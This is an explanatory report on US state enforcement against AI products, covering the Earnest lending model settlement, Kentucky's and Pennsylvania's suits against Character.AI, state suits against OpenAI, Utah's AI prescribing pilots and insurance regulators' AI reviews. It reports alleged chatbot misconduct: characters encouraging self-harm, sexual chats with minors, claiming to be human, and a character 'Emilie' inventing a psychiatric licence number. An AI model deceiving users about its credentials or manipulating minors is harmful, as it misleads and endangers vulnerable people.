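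Texas brought an early deception case over generative AI. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' records for medical staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI makes up. In September 2024 the Texas AG's office announced a settlement over the company's figures, which it alleged were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises. This remedy is sensible because a company can lower its advertised rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

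### The Earnest lending model

The Massachusetts case was more ambitious because it used consumer law against discrimination. Earnest Operations, which makes private student loans and refinances existing ones, settled with Attorney General Campbell's office for $2.5 million in July 2025. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* lists the allegations, all of which Earnest denied.

Earnest's automated underwriting generally had three stages. In the first two, "knockout rules" rejected applicants who fell short of certain thresholds. The third produced a risk score, which was used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. A higher score meant a better rate.

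The state's main objection was to the model for refinancing loans. Earnest's staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because of where they had studied. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms.

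Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule to reject anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder before they had submitted a full application. It would have rejected a doctor on a work visa with a high salary and no other debts without considering whether she could repay. The state argued that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

Underwriters' judgement also affected the results. Earnest's written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override both decisions and prices. They had five pages of factors to consider and no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm even when their score meant a higher rate. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

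According to the state, Earnest trained its refinancing model on underwriters' arbitrary choices, then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. A choice an underwriter made in 2015 could therefore affect a loan years later, when no one was left to explain it.

The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but no employee ever supplied one.

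Rejected applicants had little chance of discovering any of this. Federal law requires a lender to give specific reasons for turning someone down, and Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu did not include all the educational factors that the models used, so employees would pick another reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a reason, the file went to an employee who could not see why the underwriting model had rejected the application.

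### How consumer law did the work of civil rights law

Massachusetts used the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against lending discrimination, to bring a discrimination claim under its consumer statute. It alleged that each use of the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and therefore also violated the consumer statute. If a court accepts that the first violation establishes the second, the AG does not have to show that the practice was unscrupulous.

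The state made a broader argument about the missing tests. Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in its advertising, and the state said consumers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully and have adequate safeguards against discrimination. By this reasoning, a lender that deploys an untested model breaks consumer law even if nobody has shown that the model harmed a particular group. By contrast, a renter who brings a disparate-impact claim must first show that harm.

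No judge has ruled on this theory because Earnest settled. The ECOA part looks fairly secure because it applies an established ban. The testing argument is newer, and a court would have to accept more to adopt it.

Gray, Hall and colleagues at the law firm Paul Hastings write in *Disparate Impact Lives* (2025) that federal regulators and private plaintiffs had challenged lenders over college default rates before the AI cases, and that the issue faded as lenders changed their practices. They add that states can sue under ECOA directly, using powers from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The settlement came as federal officials were giving up on disparate impact, so the case kept the theory in use.

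### What Earnest agreed to change

| Disputed practice | When it ended | What Earnest promised |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Default Rate in the refinancing model | September 2017 | No model will use it, or a college's rank, as an input |
| Automatic rejection without a green card | June 2023 | No such rule, and no model that replicates it |
| Underwriters' freedom to override the model | 2018 | Training, controls on overrides, and records kept for four years |
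| Wrong or vague reasons for rejection | No date given | Interpretable models and a way to check each reason |
| No tests for disparate impact | No date given | Tests every year, and again after events such as a model update |

Several of the disputed practices had ended years before the settlement, so its practical value is mostly in the testing and records it requires. Earnest must appoint a team to oversee its algorithms and let employees report possible bias without repercussions. It must also keep an inventory of its models and rules, with the data behind them and the results of fair lending tests.

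For each application, Earnest has to store the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price. If it makes the loan, it also has to record whether the borrower later fell behind. These records make it possible to check whether an input such as a college's name predicts default or only lowers certain groups' scores. The AG can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. The renters who sued SafeRent had no comparable records when they filed.

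Earnest had to review its own compliance within 180 days, fix any problems within another 90 and report to the AG within 60 days after that. It must then submit annual reports for three years, until about 2029. An outside reviewer is optional.

The $2.5 million went to the state, and the AG alone decides how to spend it. She may use some of it for consumers but does not have to, so a rejected applicant has no guaranteed refund. Applicants and other agencies can still bring their own cases, because the settlement released only the AG's claims.

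### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), more than 20 million people use the app each month.

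Kentucky's deception claim is that the company's public statements did not match what users encountered. In early 2024 its website stated that the product should never produce responses likely to harm users. In October 2025 its chief executive spoke of building "the safest AI platform on the planet". Kentucky alleges that characters meanwhile had sexual conversations with minors, encouraged self-harm and assured users that they were real people, and that the company did not warn parents.

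The unfairness claim is about the design of the app, which Kentucky calls defective and unreasonably dangerous. The state objects to these features in particular:

- **Imitation of people.** Characters simulate friendship and affection. The app displays disclaimers that they are not real, but a character can contradict them in conversation.
- **Age checks.** Until late 2025 the company relied on whatever date of birth the user entered.
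- **Filters.** A journalist using an account registered to a 16-year-old got extreme dieting advice. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange, and the conversation could continue.
- **Parental controls.** A tool launched in March 2025 showed parents how long their child had spent with each character, but not what they had discussed. A child could evade it by changing the email address on the account.

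These details help the state argue that families could not reasonably avoid the harm. Kentucky also alleges that characters call themselves psychologists or doctors, and Pennsylvania later sued over the same problem under its licensing law.

Kentucky also alleges that the company used children's conversations to improve its AI model without their parents' consent. This claim relies partly on a state privacy law that had been in force for only a week when the state sued, so Kentucky asks the court to declare that continuing the practice would be illegal. The state wants the company to give up its profits under the doctrine of unjust enrichment.

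The company's likely defences include Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kentucky has already argued that the company's own model, not a third party, wrote the harmful messages, and that the company is also responsible for its design choices and safety claims. The argument is strongest for the safety claims, which the company clearly made itself. It is weaker for characters whose names, descriptions and sample dialogue came from users, because the company can say that those users supplied the harmful part.

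Free speech is another possible defence. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 the federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled with Garcia in January 2026, before the court resolved the question.

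The company can also point to its October 2025 announcement that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky responds that children can still get in by giving a false birthday and that the company could withdraw the restriction at any time.

The state had documents from the company before it sued, but state law and a confidentiality agreement required it to black out parts of the public complaint. On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted version. The Reuters reporter Horwitz (2026) writes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that this version includes transcripts of characters encouraging users to harm themselves. The state alleges that at least some of these users were children. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the company could argue that some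 users steered the conversation.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on whether the company broke the law. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October makes any large penalty harder to collect.

### Was Kentucky the first?

Utah sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, on 30 June 2025, and its suit included claims over the app's chatbot, My AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers from the firm O'Melveny described the later Kentucky case as the first state action against an AI chatbot, which is too broad.

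Utah had some evidence for its claims about Snap's chatbot, My AI. News From The States reports that the state's lawyers obtained internal messages in which senior engineering managers called the launch of My AI "reckless" because Snap had not tested it enough. State investigators also used test accounts with stated ages of 13 and 15. Snap defended its safety features and argued that Utah was trying to get around earlier court decisions, according to KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*.

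My AI was only one part of Utah's case, which also covered addictive design, drug sales and sexual extortion on Snapchat. Kentucky's suit appears to be the first by a state aimed mainly at a chatbot and its maker.

### The letters of 2025

Before they sued, many attorneys general (AGs) had warned the industry in writing. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Internal Meta documents had shown that the company allowed its AI assistants to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*. The AGs acknowledged that governments had acted too slowly on social media and promised not to repeat that mistake with AI.

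In December, 42 AGs sent a second letter to 13 companies, adding Character Technologies to the recipients. The AGs asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to users, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They were particularly worried about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. Kentucky, which signed both letters, sued Character Technologies eight days before the deadline.

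A letter like this isn't binding, but it tells the company what the AGs consider illegal. If the company continues the conduct, an AG has better evidence that it acted knowingly, which can affect penalties.

Several companies changed their products around this time. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. By February 2026, Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), though Kentucky disputes how complete Character.AI's ban is. The letters alone probably don't explain these changes, since Character.AI announced its restrictions in October 2025, before receiving either letter and while facing lawsuits from families.

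The companies could also still reverse these changes. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned in Character.AI's bankruptcy that a buyer could undo its limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### The suits against OpenAI

The number of chatbot cases rose sharply after Meta settled with 52 AGs in August 2026 over claims that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. The settlement was worth $18 billion, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's AG, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

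Seven weeks later, on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT prompts teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, which it intends for people aged 13 and over, and that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average.

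An average provides little information about the heaviest users, who are most at risk in these complaints. The states also need more evidence than a frightening transcript, which does not establish how often ChatGPT responds that way or whether OpenAI's statements misled users.

California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance claim, which states also used against opioid companies, concerns harm to the community as a whole. It does not require California to show that a company misled its customers.

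Companies often try to move such cases to federal court, and states often resist. Kentucky's complaint disclaims any federal claim to help keep its case in state court. In September 2026 a federal judge returned Florida's consumer protection suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If other judges do the same, courts in different states may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

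### Settlements and elections

General consumer law lets an AG act quickly on a new product, but it gives other companies little guidance until a court rules. The Earnest settlement, like SafeRent's, binds only the company that signed it, and another lender may decide the state would lose at trial. OpenAI made a similar point in response to the October suits, calling for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The complaint is self-interested but reasonable, since a rival company whose chatbot has worse safeguards faces no new duty if OpenAI loses.

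A large settlement can still influence competitors. Levy reports that after Meta accepted new child-safety measures, it quickly urged other companies to adopt similar ones. States can also easily copy one another, because one AG can reuse another's legal theory and much of its evidence. Kentucky hired Motley Rice, a private law firm that helped lead the opioid and social media litigation, and smaller offices could also hire outside lawyers.

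Delay is harder to fix. Earnest settled almost eight years after it stopped using the Cohort Default Rate, and by then many of the affected borrowers would have been well into repaying their loans.

Elections can also change which cases an office brings. Voters choose the AG in most states, and the governor does in a few. Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, one of the four AGs who led the December letter, left office when a new governor took over in January 2026, the month of the letter's deadline. AGs will probably keep trying to protect children from chatbots, since both Republican and Democratic AGs have sued OpenAI. Cases over lending models are more vulnerable to political change. Gray and colleagues expect lending to people who are not US citizens to remain a focus in some states, while the federal government shows little interest. In Massachusetts, whoever is AG when Earnest submits its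 last report will decide how closely to examine it.

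## Can a chatbot break the laws that license professionals?

Pennsylvania argues that the company running a chatbot can break these laws. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies because a character on its Character.AI site claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The suit relies on a medical licensing statute that predates chatbots by decades. The state has strong evidence that the claim was false, but it will be harder to show that the company made it. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either point. Other states have passed laws aimed at chatbots that pose as clinicians or offer therapy, while Utah has let AI handle some prescriptions.

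### What licensing laws forbid

Licensing laws generally ban both practising a profession without a licence and falsely claiming to hold one. An unlicensed person who puts "physician" on an office door has broken the second ban before seeing a patient. A neighbour who guesses that a rash is eczema hasn't claimed to have a licence, so the only question is whether the guess counts as practising medicine. Officials have little reason to pursue the neighbour, since people often give each other health advice. A false title does more damage because patients can't easily judge a doctor's skill and trust the licence instead.

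Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, only a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, or use a title such as "physician" to suggest authority to practise.

The act also makes a case fairly simple to bring. The State Board of Medicine can seek an injunction without showing that anyone was harmed, and a court that finds unlicensed practice must order it to stop. An attorney general suing for deception usually has to show more. But the board's remedy is narrower, because an injunction under the act brings no refunds. Other civil or criminal penalties are available separately.

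In *No AI Law, No Problem*, an article for the law firm Duane Morris, Brown argues that licensing laws are usually technology-neutral, so the lack of an AI statute does not leave a gap. That is clearly right when a person uses software to pose as a doctor, but less clear when a company's software poses as a doctor without being told to.

### The investigator and "Emilie"

The state's evidence is a single conversation, set out in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address, created a character for himself and searched the site for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

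He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that it technically could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the United Kingdom. When he asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said that it was, said it had worked in Philadelphia for a time and gave an invalid licence number.

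Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026, so the character was in use. The figure is weak evidence of harm, though, because the petition does not state how many people those interactions involved, how many of them lived in Pennsylvania or how many received the claim about a licence.

Pennsylvania wants a court to order Character.AI to stop the unlawful practice of medicine, and it is not asking for money. It is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, according to the Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

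Obeying such an order would take more than deleting Emilie. Users have created over 18 million characters, and the petition does not list which ones to remove. The company could block words such as "psychiatrist" in names and descriptions. But a character described only as a good listener might still claim a licence during a conversation, so the company would also have to screen replies as its model writes them.

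Pennsylvania expects to find more cases. Its Department of State has a 12-member AI task force and takes complaints about bots by form, hotline and email. The task force also looks at whether licensed professionals are misusing companion bots, so a therapist who passes clients to one could face discipline.

### Who practises when a user wrote the character?

The act applies to persons, and software is not a person, so the state has to attribute Emilie's words to Character Technologies. The petition alleges both that the company practises medicine by allowing a character to pose as a doctor and that the company itself practises through its AI system.

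Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, describes the suit as a case about enabling unlawful practice. But the provisions quoted in the petition ban practising medicine, or claiming to, without a licence, and do not mention allowing someone else to do so. Renters suing SafeRent in Massachusetts could rely on a state ban on aiding discrimination, whereas Pennsylvania's petition cites no ban on aiding unlicensed medical practice.

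The second route depends on who wrote which words. According to the law firm Dechert, a user created Emilie, so the user probably wrote the description too. But unless the creator put the licence number in the character's instructions, the company's model made it up when the investigator asked. The company's records should show which happened. If the model made it up, the company would resemble a clinic whose receptionist tells callers that she is a doctor, even though the clinic never told her to. Character Technologies would probably compare itself to a costume shop, which is not responsible for what a customer does in a white coat.

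A win for the state would not settle whether general assistants such as ChatGPT practise medicine when they answer questions about symptoms without posing as a doctor. The petition's specific complaints are about Emilie's use of the title of psychiatrist and a false licence number. Emilie offered an assessment, but the petition does not describe it carrying one out. Brown thinks that offering diagnostic impressions or recommending treatment can be enough to trigger existing law. If so, officials would have to distinguish chatbots from medical encyclopedias, which the Emilie case does not require.

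### Does a disclaimer cure a false claim?

The company has publicly responded that its users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment and roleplay. Every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person, and the company tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. In the disclaimers, the company also tells users to treat everything a character says as fiction, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*.

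Dechert summarises the resulting legal argument that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Reliance matters much less here than when a victim sues for losses, because the board can act without a victim.

A better version of the company's argument is that statements made in open fiction are not claims at all. Medical boards don't object when an actor in a hospital drama says he is a doctor. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and the investigator also created his own character, so the company can argue that both sides were role-playing.

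The state's best reply is that the investigator had by then asked about a real licence in Pennsylvania. An actor who got that question from a worried member of the audience would drop the part, but Emilie gave a false licence number. A general notice that everything is made up does little to correct a specific false answer, particularly if the user is depressed and has been coming back for weeks.

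The wording of the notice matters too. A user can know that Emilie is not human and still believe that the state has approved it to assess patients. The warning against professional advice addresses that belief more directly than the reminder that characters are not real people. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration has asked legislators to require companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. Neither that proposal nor the administration's three others on companion bots would stop a bot from claiming a licence.

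### Section 230 and free speech

If the company invokes Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' content, Pennsylvania could argue, as Kentucky has, that the company's own model wrote the words. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material. If the model invented the licence number, the company probably helped create it and so loses protection for that reply. Most of this defence would therefore also depend on the records that show who made the claim to a licence.

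Recent case law in the region does not favour the company. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let a mother sue TikTok over videos its algorithm recommended to her daughter, because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression. Emilie's replies look even more like the company's own, since the model composed them instead of choosing among other people's videos. The decision does not bind Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court, where the Emilie case is pending, but its judges may find it persuasive.

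If the replies are the company's own expression, as that reasoning implies, the company can instead claim free speech protection for them. The settlement with Megan Garcia left open whether that protection applies.

Supreme Court decisions help each side a little. In 2012 the Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so a statement does not lose its protection merely because it is false. But the lead opinion distinguished laws against impersonating government officers, and giving a patient a fake licence number is closer to impersonation than to boasting. In 2018 the Court refused to give professionals' speech less protection as a category, but accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech.

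Advice is harder to regulate than professional titles. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that Texas had unlawfully restricted the speech of Ronald Hines, a Texas veterinarian who had advised pet owners by email without examining their animals. Unlike Emilie, Hines had not invented any qualifications. Pennsylvania has a much safer case against a chatbot that claims a false licence than it would have against one that only gave its opinion on antidepressants.

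### The suit during the company's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing their police or regulatory powers. According to notes on the bankruptcy code reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, Congress meant the exception to be narrow, covering actions to protect public health and safety but not actions to protect a government's own financial interest in the company's property.

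Pennsylvania's suit fits the exception well. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has applied the exception to a Federal Trade Commission case that sought only injunctive and equitable relief, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *An FTC Suit Under the Sherman and FTC Acts*. Duane Morris describes a case over oil wells in which a federal court in Pennsylvania went further, looking at the purpose of the government's action even though the government wanted a bond and a fine. Under that approach, enforcement aimed at public safety can continue even when money is involved. The Emilie case concerns health and seeks no money, so the decision to ask only for an order now looks useful.

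The sale of the business is a bigger threat to the case. On 2 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the Character.AI brand, website, apps and AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Once the sale closes, Character Technologies will no longer run the site, so an order telling it to stop would change little. The state would probably have to bring the buyer into the case or sue it separately. The act would apply to anything the buyer's characters claimed after the sale, because the purchase doesn't include a licence to practise medicine.

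The attorneys general who intervened in the bankruptcy in October tried to deal with this in advance. Their notice to the court included Pennsylvania's petition as an exhibit (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining notice of interest*). Among other conditions, they wanted any buyer to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or attorneys (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The company's standard sale contract left out all of their conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The court could still add such terms when it approves a sale.

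### Statutes written for chatbots

Some legislatures have stopped relying on old licensing laws alone. Dechert lists Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee among the states that have restricted AI in mental and behavioural health care. California has a broader law on AI products that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The Nevada, Illinois and California laws take different approaches:

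| Law | What it bans | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or that a chatbot is a therapist or doctor | The state's public health division | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | Offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | The state's professional licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
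| California, AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | Titles or phrases, in an AI product or its advertising, that imply a licensed person is providing care | The licensing board for the profession concerned | Depends on the profession's own licensing law |

Character Technologies would face legal trouble over Emilie under all of these laws, but for different reasons. In Nevada, the main question would be whether the company had represented a chatbot as a psychiatrist. In California, the issue would be the words "doctor of psychiatry" in the product. California's law applies to companies that develop or deploy AI, which makes it easier to hold the company responsible without arguing over who is practising. Illinois would have to show that the company was offering therapy, and Character Technologies would answer that it was offering entertainment.

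The Illinois approach also reaches further because it covers therapy bots that are open about being bots. It targets therapy without a licensed therapist, though therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Its weakness is that it exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so a company can sell a "wellness companion" that has much the same conversations with the same people. Officials then have to judge from what the product does whether it is therapy, which takes far more work than reading an advert.

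A New York bill, S7263A, which the state Senate passed on 26 May 2026, would prevent a chatbot's operator from escaping liability by telling users that they are dealing with a non-human system. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Dechert. An earlier version also let users sue, but the Senate passed the bill without that right. Character.AI may still have an argument under this wording, because its notice also tells users that the conversation is fiction.

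State statutes cannot remove the federal defences, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it and the First Amendment overrides both. A company sued under one of the newer laws could therefore raise the same arguments about who wrote the words and whether they are protected speech. The newer laws do define the violation more clearly and, in Nevada and Illinois, provide for fines.

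Neither Kentucky nor Pennsylvania used a statute of this kind against Character.AI. Nevada and Illinois rely on agencies that mostly supervise health services and licence holders and may have little experience investigating a software company in another state. Pennsylvania's method would suit them, because one investigator with a free account gathered all the facts for its case.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

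Utah has let AI do some of the work that licensing laws reserve for licensed professionals. A 2024 law created a state office for AI policy that can relax specific rules for a company while it tests a product under a written agreement. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the health company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Utah has since approved a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions.

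In the Doctronic pilot, physicians review the AI's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one. It passes uncertain cases to a physician.

The first stage would catch a tool that fails often but not one that fails rarely. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious mistakes. Later checks on a sample of cases are therefore as important as the early reviews, especially for drugs where mistakes take months to show.

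Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose, and because patients come to harm when they run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment. The medical objection is that a renewal is often the only time anyone checks whether the patient has become pregnant, started another drug or developed kidney trouble. An AI can ask about all of these, but it depends on what the patient knows and reports. New prescriptions carry more risk because the AI also has to get the diagnosis right.

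Utah's approach conflicts with Pennsylvania's suit less than it first appears to. Utah gave a named company permission for a defined task and can withdraw it, and patients know they are dealing with an AI. Emilie had no permission and gave a false licence number. The states differ more in the options they give an honest company. Under Pennsylvania's act, an injunction lasts until the defendant obtains a licence, which a software company cannot do. In Utah, the same company could apply to the AI office to run a pilot.

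## How do insurance departments check insurers' algorithms?

Insurance departments check algorithms mainly by asking insurers for their records. An insurer needs a state licence to sell policies and has to open its files to regulators, so officials can ask how a model works before any customer complains. About half the states have told insurers what to document about AI, and twelve have been trying out a shared questionnaire. Colorado and New York also want insurers to check their results for discrimination. Little of this work is public, and no department appears to have announced a fine against an insurer for breaking its AI rules.

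### Rate filings and examinations

Insurance pricing depends on charging riskier customers more, so insurance codes generally ban only "unfair" discrimination, which traditionally means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. Many states also forbid insurers from using certain facts, such as race. A credit-based score that predicts claims will usually be allowed even if it raises prices for Black customers more often, whereas a renter could challenge a similar tenant-screening score for its disparate impact.

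Insurance departments see many pricing models before insurers start using them or soon after. Car and home insurers usually have to file their rates with supporting data. California must approve a rate before the insurer can charge it, while some other states let the insurer charge it first and can object later. Life insurers generally don't need approval for their prices, so a department may learn about their models only by asking.

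Rate review can stop a bad model early. Allstate asked Maryland regulators to accept a formula for moving existing customers to new car insurance prices, and they rejected it as discriminatory. Consumer Reports and the news site The Markup analysed the filing in 2020 and found that the formula would have given the steepest increases to customers who already paid the most, while people due a large cut would have got a tiny one.

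Market conduct examinations come later. Examiners request files, draw a sample and check each file in it against the insurance code. The insurer can respond to a draft report before the department adopts it. Examiners work from a handbook by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write shared standards. The handbook generally uses a 7 percent error rate as the benchmark for claims.

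That benchmark suits human adjusters better than software. A program that wrongly underpaid 4 percent of 100,000 claims would meet the benchmark despite making 4,000 underpayments. Its errors might also all involve one unusual kind of claim, which a random sample can easily miss. To find such errors, examiners need the model and its test results as well as the claim files.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

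The NAIC (2023) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that December. It opens with a reminder that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with insurance law. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*), and each commissioner can issue it without going to the legislature. But it creates no offence of its own, so a department has to punish a breach of the underlying insurance law.

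Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for managing its AI systems, with stricter controls where a mistake could do more harm. The department can ask for:

- the programme itself, and the names of the people responsible for it, up to the board
- an inventory of AI systems and models
- the sources of the data, and checks on its quality and possible bias
- tests of each model before and during use, including checks for declining accuracy
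- contracts with software vendors, and the insurer's own checks on them

Insurance departments can usually oversee software vendors only through insurers, so the bulletin tells insurers to seek contract terms that let them audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. A large insurer can probably get those terms, but a small one buying a standard product may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

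By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had rules or guidance of their own. The other 22 states had neither, although their ordinary insurance laws still apply to decisions made by software.

### The examination questionnaire

The bulletin describes what an insurer should have on file, and regulators then needed a consistent way to ask for it. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* is a set of four questionnaires, which the association calls exhibits:

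1. **Exhibit A** is a count of the insurer's AI systems and models in each part of the business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. The insurer separates models that affect consumers from models that affect its finances.
2. **Exhibit B** covers how the company governs AI. Insurers explain, for instance, whether a person reviews the output, how they find errors and whether they cut staff when they brought a system in.
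3. **Exhibit C** asks for details of each high-risk model.
4. **Exhibit D** covers the data that goes into the models.

Regulators can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer makes little use of AI. This saves work, but it relies on the insurer answering Exhibit A honestly and completely. The insurer also sets the criteria for which models count as high-risk, and regulators may accept the insurer's own threshold for what is large enough to report. An insurer that rates a claims model's risk too low could therefore keep it out of Exhibit C, unless the examiner asks for the full inventory and disagrees with the rating.

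Insurers have objected to the scope. They have long set prices with generalised linear models, which are standard statistical formulas that estimate, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. In June 2026 a representative of mutual insurers asked whether predictive and rules-based models should count as AI. The regulators kept generalised linear models in the August draft and gave them their own column. Keeping them seems right, because an old formula can discriminate as easily as a new one and customers cannot tell which kind priced their policy.

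Twelve states have tried the questionnaire since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana were not on the NAIC's May list of states with the bulletin or their own AI guidance, so a department can evidently ask the questions without first issuing rules. The NAIC has no authority to make states take part, as Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, told the industry, according to NAIC minutes (2025).

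PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised insurers to treat a request as if it were an early examination, because the answers could influence what regulators examine next.

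The states' published findings concern the questionnaire, not the insurers. By June at least one state had reached Exhibit C, and the group had found that key terms needed tighter definitions, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Companies were unsure, for instance, which models were "material" and how an AI programme differed from a governance programme. The next draft clarified these terms. Regulators planned to consider the final version at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November 2026.

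Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told regulators in August 2026 that insurers most consistently answered questions about control by saying that a human is in the loop. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, and Imsirovic said he had not seen many. The NAIC working group's minutes for that month also record his proposal for a better test, which is whether the company can show a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process.

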